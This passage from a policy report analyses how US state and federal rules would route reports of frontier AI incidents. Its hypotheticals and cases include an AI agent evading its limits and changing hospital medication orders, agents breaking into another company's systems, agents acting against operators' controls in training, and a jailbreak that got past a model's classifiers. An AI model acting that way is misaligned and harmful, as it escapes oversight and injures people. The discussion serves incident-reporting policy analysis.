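DIGIT could still use these contacts informally, and someone at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York would answer its call. But the Federal Reserve has no general authority over AI developers and little expertise in weapons or stolen model weights. It would be the right agency to call first if AI agents were attacking the payments system. For most other incidents the act covers, the Federal Reserve would have to find another agency to take the report.

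The banking link might offer one legal advantage. Exemption 8 of the federal Freedom of Information Act covers material related to examination, operating or condition reports prepared for an agency that supervises financial institutions. DFS is such an agency, and courts have read the exemption broadly, so someone could argue that it covers a report filed with DIGIT. The argument seems weak to me on a plain reading, since the company is not a financial institution and an incident report is not an examination. It is also untested, because DIGIT has not yet received any reports.

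DFS mainly contributes its staff's experience with short deadlines, confidential filings and companies that are reluctant to report. An emergency office has better links to police and hospitals than DFS does, and New York's own emergency services division, which helped to set up DIGIT, may be DFS's most useful route to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Illinois

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the state Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a form much like California's and New York's, and adds that both offices will also receive redacted reports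 from independent auditors, which neither of the other states requires. Sources disagree about when the duties begin. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the beginning of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028. Neither office is federal, so a federal agency would probably have to get its copy from one of them.

### One incident, three reports

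Suppose a San Francisco company supplies an AI agent to a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Buffalo. On 1 March 2028, after the Illinois duty has begun on either account of its start date, the company discovers that the agent has evaded its limits and changed medication orders, and that patients in both cities have been injured. Staff have already shut the agent down, so the 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply. California and New York require reports of a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and Illinois follows substantially the same scheme.

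| State | Who receives the report | Latest filing date | Duty to send it to a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | 4 March | None; DIGIT may share it |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 4 March | No federal recipient named |
| California | Cal OES | 16 March | None; Cal OES or the Attorney General may share it |

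The federal government might receive no report, because each state could decide that the danger had passed or assume that one of the other two had already called. Officials in all three states would have acted lawfully, and federal health officials would learn about the agent from the news, even if hospitals in other states were still running it.

The FBI might receive only one report. DIGIT could send it a copy on 5 March, containing what the company had learned in its first three days. By mid-March the company may have traced the cause to a flaw in every copy of the agent, and it could include that in its California filing. New York's act lets the company amend its earlier report but doesn't require it to, so the FBI could be left with the least complete version.

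Three reports of the same incident might also reach different federal agencies. Cal OES might send its copy to the FBI, Illinois to the Department of Homeland Security, and DIGIT to the Commerce Department. California and New York don't require a report to include a case number or list the other governments the company has told. Someone comparing three short statements written up to 12 days apart could easily count them as two or even three incidents. Members of the public may also file reports, which could add a fourth.

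The company would have its own reason to make the three versions agree, because a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained them would look for differences. The safest way to avoid any is to write one brief, careful statement and file it everywhere. Duplicates would then be easier to spot, but an investigator would learn no more from the three filings than from one.

The states could fix much of this without Congress. They could agree on a shared reference number and on which state contacts the federal government, perhaps the one where the developer has its headquarters. New York already lists coordination with other agencies as a reason for DIGIT to share a report, and DIGIT could ask for the reference number on its form. The states would still have to choose which federal agency to contact.

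## The Commerce Department's voluntary testing centre

A state official deciding which federal agency to call would probably think first of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff test new models from the largest developers, often before public release, so they already know the companies and the technology. CAISI is part of NIST and works with developers only under voluntary agreements.

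### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It continued after Biden's executive order on AI ended, but its purpose changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He also made it industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* restated this role in May 2026.

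The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. Most documents about it, including the announcements of its testing agreements, use the earlier name.

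CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Croxton and colleagues estimated that an incident hub alone would cost at least as much as CAISI's whole budget, so CAISI could hardly run one and keep testing models without more money. It has also lost staff. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

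The centre has no founding statute, so a commerce secretary could close or redirect it without congressional approval. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That brought the total to five developers, not including Meta, which also builds advanced models.

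NIST described the same arrangement for all five. CAISI may evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do other research with the company. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers want to know what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. Some of the testing may take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

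NIST's description of the agreements mentions information-sharing but not incidents. If Google found that one of its models had given a user real help in growing a pathogen, the published terms would not require it to tell CAISI, and they set no deadline for a voluntary report. The agreements may contain more than NIST's summary, but a reporting duty would be a large thing to leave out.

The summary also mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model or a test result. CAISI could presumably end the agreement, but the government would then know even less about that company's models. CAISI's best leverage is probably that developers value its testing, since a government team with access to classified information can check for dangers that a company's own staff are not cleared to discuss.

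### CAISI against the four tests

CAISI has no duty to receive incident reports, and its role as a contact point covers only testing, research and best practices. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have developers report critical safety incidents to the centre, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

The centre came closest to having a role in receiving incident reports in October 2026, when it wrote ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They cover AI agents that act against their operators' controls during training or testing, and one recommended step is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices would not cover the theft of a model or a customer's use of a model to plan an attack.

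CAISI could protect a report better than a federal office that got its copy from California. A company that shares information under an agreement can ask CAISI directly for a written promise of confidentiality, which should help satisfy the Supreme Court's test for withholding business information. If the agreement is formally a cooperative research and development agreement, a type that federal laboratories use with industry, a separate statute also bars the government from disclosing the company's confidential commercial information. Neither protection would by itself keep the report out of court.

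The centre can also reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group it convenes of government experts on AI and national security. These experts can take part in the centre's evaluations and comment on them. When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, but not the FBI.

A committee of experts is useful for judging test results, but less so for handling an emergency outside working hours. NIST's announcement sets out no procedure for sending an urgent finding to the FBI or CISA, and specifies no threshold, deadline or responsible officer. CAISI's staff could still contact either agency directly, and in a serious case they surely would.

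CAISI has no power to act on what it learns. It cannot subpoena a company's records, fine the company or order it to withdraw a model. NIST writes standards and takes measurements, and companies decide what to do with the results, including whether to improve a product after a CAISI test.

### What the June 2026 executive order changed

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the three new agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing. The order deals with what advanced models can do for hackers and gives the leading roles to agencies other than CAISI.

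The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

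- ask the government whether a model it was developing qualified as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose the partners who would get early access.

The three agencies must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. A developer with a powerful new model might now deal with CAISI under its agreement and with the NSA under the order, but neither arrangement requires the developer to report an incident.

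The order created a channel for warnings about software flaws by telling the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse with industry, where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse is useful when an AI model finds a flaw in a bank's payment software, but it has no stated role when a model escapes from its test environment.

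The confidentiality terms also cover only the government's access to models, not reports about what a model has done. Another section of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors therefore have more reason to want incident reports, but the order gave them no new way to obtain them.

The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but only ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter about the Mythos and Fable models.

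### How officials learned about the Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

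Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the discovery then reached the government partly by luck. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted hacking posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

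At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Neither account mentions CAISI, industry's designated contact point, among the offices the companies called.

The information reached the government quickly because Jassy could speak to a Cabinet secretary within hours. An independent researcher with the same finding would have had to guess which office to write to. Anthropic knew about the bypass before the government did, but it had no duty to report it. California's law would not have required a report either, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

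### Which office acted, and under what authority

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At about 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at Anthropic told Axios. The two sides' accounts of these conversations differ. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in any detail.

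Lutnick signed the letter using export-control powers that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The bureau's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching a foreign military-intelligence service. Lutnick said he feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its 2018 power over emerging technologies.

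Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed letter". The government can send one to a single company without a public rule or advance notice. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, the government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call, whereas most regulators would need months to do anything comparable.

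The speed depended on a broad reading of the law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Users of Fable 5 never received a copy of the model. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

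Foreign espionage was a reasonable concern, but the remedy was crude. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so a rule about foreigners also shut out Americans. The power to order a specific fix or suspend one feature would have suited the problem better, but no one in the Commerce Department clearly had it.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

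Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, an opinion Anthropic had an obvious interest in publicizing.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had never been serious. In its own tests, less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the affair by fixing the problem or pausing access. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger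 technical argument, although officials may have known things they could not publish.

CAISI exists to answer questions of severity like this one, but its known contribution to resolving the dispute was testing the safeguards after the shutdown. No public account describes it examining Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter. If it had, the government would have had its own technical opinion while the two sides were still talking.

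Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded a commitment by Anthropic, as part of the settlement, to inform the government of malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. CAISI's published agreements contain no such commitment. The other two commitments in the letter were to detect and address security risks, and to work with officials on standards for releasing models. Anthropic separately promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it found significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to show officials its threat reports before publishing them.

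Both promises are vague and bind only Anthropic. Anthropic's own pledge has no deadline and names no agency to receive the notifications, and the company decides which jailbreaks are significant. Lutnick's control over licences still gives Anthropic a reason to keep the promises, but he exercises that control through the export bureau. CAISI could not have offered to lift the restrictions, because it had no power to impose them.

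### Should CAISI stay voluntary?

The best reason for leaving CAISI as it is is that developers are candid with it. They give it models without their safeguards, and they might be far less willing to do that if the testers could fine them or take a product off the market. Amazon's experience would make any company cautious. One of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their employer having "snitched" on Anthropic. If a worrying test result at CAISI could trigger the same response within a day, a company's lawyers would want to review everything before the testers saw it.

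Voluntary agreements are also easier to change than regulations. CAISI revised its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI after the change of administration without a public rulemaking, and NIST designed the current agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A regulation specifying tests for 2024 models would already be out of date.

CAISI can also build expertise without having power over anyone. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop. This knowledge would help the FBI judge whether a report about a suspicious user described a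 real threat or a student doing an assignment.

Critics can still object that testing is a poor substitute for incident reporting. The government tested Fable 5 before its release but learned about the bypass from another company. A test before release cannot reveal what thousands of users will discover in the following week. CAISI may also assess released models, but it has to know there is something to look for.

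Some also doubt the centre's independence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, citing two former officials, that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Supporters of the arrangement think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Congress had already begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of some AI systems. Outsiders have lost a way to check whether the testing still works, though officials who can see those assessments are unaffected.

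The larger complaint is that voluntary testing leaves the government few options between a request and a shutdown. Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that "things feel very ad hoc". In an August letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators also called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

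The June directive has also made testing less voluntary in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, even though the executive order had disclaimed such a requirement. Someone familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime". A developer that refuses to deal with CAISI faces no penalty from CAISI, but the directive showed that another part of the Commerce Department can act against developers.

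The arguments for voluntary cooperation are mostly about testing. They are much weaker against a duty to report incidents, because a company could keep voluntarily letting CAISI test its models while the law required it to report a theft or an escape. The aviation system that Croxton and colleagues admired similarly pairs voluntary reports with a regulator.

A bill introduced while the export controls on Anthropic were still in force would require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The secretary who received those reports could also sign another export-control letter, so companies would want to know before filing whether a report could be used to justify one.

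## Existing federal reporting rules applied to a theft of model weights

Until Congress passes a bill like that one, a developer's federal reporting duties come from laws on hacking, investor protection and defence contracting. Some of these laws could apply to a theft of model weights because it is similar enough to an ordinary cyberattack, though they were not written with frontier AI in mind.

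Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American developer's servers and copies the weights of its most capable model, which is capable enough in biology to help someone make a weapon. The thieves take no personal data and no service goes down, so customers notice nothing. On Monday 7 December 2026, the developer's security team becomes confident about what happened.

No state law on frontier AI would require a report of this theft of model weights. Data breach disclosure laws would not either, because they protect personal information.

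### The FBI

Breaking into the servers violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Taking the weights for a foreign government violates the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 if the weights qualify as a trade secret. Neither law requires the developer to report the theft, but it may call its local FBI field office or file a complaint online with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Federal rules require companies with a security clearance for classified work to promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations to the FBI. The duty isn't limited to classified systems, so it would probably cover the theft of commercial weights, although a lawyer could argue that "espionage" means only the theft of government secrets. A developer without a clearance would not have to report such a theft to the FBI, even if its model were equally dangerous.

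Of the bodies in this example, the FBI can do the most about the thieves. Its agents can get warrants, seize servers inside the United States and warn other companies the same group is attacking. Prosecutors can bring charges, and they have already used the Economic Espionage Act in a case over AI secrets, against a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. That defendant lived in California, but intelligence officers who stay abroad rarely face trial. An indictment also doesn't recover the weights.

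The developer might still hesitate to call the FBI, because investigators will ask how good its security was. To prove that the weights were a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the developer took reasonable measures to protect them. The FBI has no power to make the developer improve its security.

### CISA and the unfinished CIRCIA rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, comes closest to a general federal duty to report a theft like this one. Under the U.S. Code, a "covered entity" must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The developer in the example would have until Thursday 10 December to report the theft. The ransom rule would not matter because spies rarely demand ransom.

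CIRCIA's reporting requirements have not yet taken effect. They start only on dates set in a final rule, which CISA had to issue within 18 months of publishing its proposal in April 2024. CISA missed that deadline in October 2025. It then missed a target of September 2026 and sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

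*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the CIRCIA rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so no company could be required to file a CIRCIA report with CISA in early December. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gave early 2027 as the expected start of the reporting duty.

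#### Whether a developer is covered

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors to which CIRCIA applies, but most frontier developers would probably be covered as part of the information technology sector. Under CISA's proposal, a company in one of the sectors is covered if it exceeds the government's size limit for a small business, which for software publishers is $47 million in revenue (Venable, 2024). California's revenue threshold for a large frontier developer is far higher, so any large developer that counts as a software publisher would also exceed the CIRCIA limit.

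The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), also covers any company that knowingly provides information technology services to the federal government, whatever its size. A developer that sells a chatbot to a single federal agency would probably qualify. Coverage would be least clear for a young laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has few customers, none of them federal, even though its weights could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

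CISA could still narrow these tests. It estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, and industry and members of Congress complained that this was too many. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, nobody outside the government yet knows how the agency has responded.

Some people want to remove the doubt by making AI its own critical infrastructure sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that ARI proposed this in August 2026, with CISA as the lead agency and model weights expressly included. Designation would also give developers free federal help with security and access to threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to be covered one day, through either a new sector or an existing one. He said the space and cloud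 computing industries have made similar requests, and predicted that choosing a lead agency for AI would start a turf war.

#### Whether the theft counts

The theft would probably count as a reportable incident. CISA's proposed rule covers any cyber incident that causes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", even if every service keeps running. Its examples include a large-scale data breach, any other "meaningful exfiltration of data", and persistent access by an unauthorised outsider. CISA would also consider the type and volume of the data and the impact of the loss. Frontier weights are among the most valuable files a company can lose, so the agency would probably not treat their theft as minor.

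CIRCIA has a much lower threshold for reporting than California does, and it also requires a fuller report. The developer would have to describe the flaws the intruders exploited, the defences it had in place, the intruders' methods, any information that identifies them, and the categories of information they took. It would then have to send updates whenever substantial new information emerged, until it had resolved the incident.

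The required contents of a report to CISA cover the break-in but not what the stolen model weights can do. CISA might learn that the intruders took proprietary software but not that the software could help someone grow a pathogen. The developer may add that information voluntarily, but it would have an obvious reason not to.

#### What CISA could do with the report

CISA must immediately review a report for links to a continuing threat, and then send anonymised warnings to others who may be at risk. A rival developer using the same cloud software could learn from a warning how the intruders got in. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information and then issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can enforce in court. CISA can't order the developer to fix its security or withdraw a model.

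CIRCIA protects reports far better than any of the state laws do. It exempts them from FOIA and state public-records laws. It also bars reports, and any drafts written solely to prepare them, from evidence and from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents. A plaintiff can still demand the company's server logs and internal emails, because they exist for other reasons.

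The act also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company based on information obtained solely from its report to CISA. The main exception is for government bodies that accept CISA reports as meeting their own reporting rules. The ban would ease the fear that followed the June export-control letter, because the Commerce Department couldn't restrict the developer's models based on a CIRCIA report alone. It could still act if it learned the same facts from someone else, as it did when Amazon's chief executive passed on the Fable 5 findings.

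A company that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection. If its answers to the subpoena suggest grounds for a prosecution or a regulatory action, CISA may give them to the Attorney General or a regulator, who may use them against the company.

CIRCIA's legal protections may already be available for voluntary reports. The law lets any company report a cyber incident voluntarily with the same safeguards, and the clause that delays mandatory reporting doesn't mention voluntary reports. A developer that discovered a theft in December 2026 and wanted to tell the government could probably get its best legal protection by filing with CISA. According to Mascellino, the agency expanded its incident form that autumn to collect more detail about attackers' methods, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

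### Public companies and the four-day rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the developer in the example decided this on Wednesday 9 December, it would have to file by Tuesday 15 December. Companies must make the decision without unreasonable delay, so they can't put it off to avoid the deadline.

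The rule applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta because they are publicly traded. Privately owned developers do not have to report a theft to the SEC. Listed companies have some room to judge whether a theft matters enough to report. Alphabet could argue that losing one model does not matter much to a business of its size, but a company that mainly sells access to one family of models would struggle to make that argument.

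The SEC disclosure is public, so the thieves would learn that the company had detected them, which makes it a strange way to report espionage to the government. The rule lets a company leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. It also allows a delay, initially of up to 30 days, if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies request a delay through the FBI, so a listed developer that wanted one would have to tell the FBI about the theft, which is probably the rule's most useful effect here.

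The SEC can investigate and fine a company for a late or misleading disclosure. It has no authority over the stolen weights and no role in finding the thieves.

### Pentagon suppliers

A clause in many defence contracts requires suppliers to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. The clause covers incidents that affect a system holding certain sensitive but unclassified defence information, or the supplier's ability to provide support that the military has designated as operationally critical.

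The developer's duty would therefore depend on what else was on the servers. If they also held technical data for a Pentagon project, the developer would have to report by 10 December, even if the thieves copied only the weights. If the weights were on a separate commercial system, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. Contracts solely for standard off-the-shelf products don't carry the clause. A bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers would add a reporting duty specific to AI.

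The Pentagon has unusually practical powers to investigate. The contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access to them on request, so military specialists could examine the break-in themselves and assess the damage to defence programmes. This access comes from the contract, so the Pentagon would have no comparable right at a developer that doesn't sell to it.

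| Body | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline in the example | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Only if it holds a security clearance | Promptly, if cleared | Investigate, seize servers, support charges |
| CISA | Not yet; probably, once the CIRCIA rule takes effect | 10 December, had the rule been in force | Warn others; demand information |
| SEC | Only if it is publicly traded and the theft is material | 15 December, if it decided on 9 December | Penalise late or misleading disclosure |
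| Pentagon | Only if the theft affects covered defence information or critical support | 10 December | Examine the affected systems; assess the damage |

A privately owned developer without a clearance or a relevant defence contract could lawfully tell none of them.

### When an AI system causes the harm

In each of these rules, the duty to report depends on the company's status or on what it lost. Changing the example so that the model does the damage shows how far this pattern extends. Suppose that four companies build products on the same frontier model, and that a flaw in the model causes an accident in each:

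- an AI agent corrupts a bank's payment records and halts transfers;
- the software in a hospital's infusion pump sets a fatal dose;
- a driver-assistance system steers a car into a pedestrian;
- an agent with access to a utility's control system cuts power to a city.

| Setting | Who reports | To whom, and how fast | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The bank | Its main federal regulator, within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred | Order changes at the bank; fine it |
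| Hospital device | The manufacturer; also the hospital, if a patient dies | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA): 30 days for the manufacturer, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for the hospital | Order a recall |
| Car | The carmaker | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five days under the 2025 version of its order | Order a recall |
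| Power grid | The utility | The Energy Department, within one hour if a cyber event interrupts operations | Issue emergency orders to utilities, if the president declares a grid emergency |

The developer doesn't have to report any of the four accidents to a federal agency. The bank rule might come closest to requiring a report. It requires certain service providers to warn their bank customers about serious disruptions lasting four hours or more, and each bank then decides whether it has to tell its regulator.

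NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a partial exception to the pattern because the use of an AI system does trigger the report. The order applies only to crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use. But it defines these systems by what they do in a car. A carmaker that replaced one frontier model with another would have the same duty to report, and the company that trained the model would still have no duty under the order.

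These rules would not cover some AI failures. If the bank's agent approved thousands of bad loans while every computer worked normally, the 36-hour rule would probably not apply, because it requires harm to an information system or to the data in it. The FDA rule covers only medical devices, so a nurse who followed a general chatbot's advice on a dose might cause the same death without any manufacturer having to report it.

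Requiring the bank or the carmaker to report makes sense because it has the evidence, and the agency it reports to understands the industry and can order a fix. A bank examiner can make a bank disconnect a model without knowing how the model was trained. For an accident confined to one company, the existing rules probably work better than a new AI office would.

Existing reporting rules work badly when several accidents have the same cause. Four agencies would receive four reports at different times, and none of the rules clearly requires a report to name the underlying model. The developer might be the only company able to see the common cause, and it would have no duty to report to the federal government. The same gap would have appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under CIRCIA the company that "experiences" an incident reports it, so any duty would have fallen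 on Hugging Face.

Recent White House discussions have also focused on reporting by victims. On 12 November the administration's AI task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

A developer with no duty to report may still want to warn others, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages this by protecting companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or each other. An indicator is technical information about a threat, such as the attack method, the software flaw it exploited, or the address of a server the attackers used. Indicators can also include a description of the stolen information. In the example, the developer could tell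 both CISA and a rival laboratory how the intruders got in and that they took model weights.

The law requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It also shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange indicators with competitors, exempts the indicators from FOIA, and bars governments from using them to regulate a company's lawful activities. The company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

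The law's liability protection covers only the act of sharing, so a customer or shareholder could still sue the developer for poor security. To be protected when sharing with the government, a company generally has to use the channel that CISA runs, so an email to the testing staff at CAISI might not qualify. The law also covers only cyber threats. A developer that caught a user getting help with a pathogen would have no indicator to share unless hacking was involved.

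The law is also close to expiring. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that it was due to end on 30 September 2025, lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and lapsed again early in 2026. *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026.

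The developer in the example would have until that Friday to share its findings. The law still protects anything companies shared before it expired, but it would not protect the same message sent the following Monday unless Congress had acted.

Most of Congress appears to want a longer extension. The defence policy bill that the House has passed would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The safeguards for voluntary reports under CIRCIA have no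 expiry date, so a lapse would not affect them.

### Gold Eagle and the promised AI centre

The 2015 law also supports the clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump ordered in June. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and the Treasury Department, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. In a July letter, several industry associations said the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" if the 2015 law lapsed, Federal News Network reported.

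If thieves stole model weights by exploiting a flaw in widely used software, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help get the flaw fixed elsewhere. It doesn't collect reports of weight thefts, and it has no investigators.

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Trump administration promised in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, might have been a more natural place for reports of stolen model weights. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the White House's national cyber director. Security teams at banks, hospitals and electric utilities already use similar centres to exchange warnings.

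There is no known public record that the AI centre had opened by early December 2026. The plan describes it as a place to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Even if the centre has opened, the plan does not require developers to report incidents to it or give it power to investigate them. If it followed the usual model, members would choose what to share, and they could be reluctant to tell competitors about their worst failures.

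### Passing a report between agencies

CIRCIA has the best federal rule for getting a report to an agency that can use it. It requires CISA to make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. The president or a designee decides which agencies those are. For stolen weights, they could include the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department. Neither California nor New York sets such a deadline for sharing reports.

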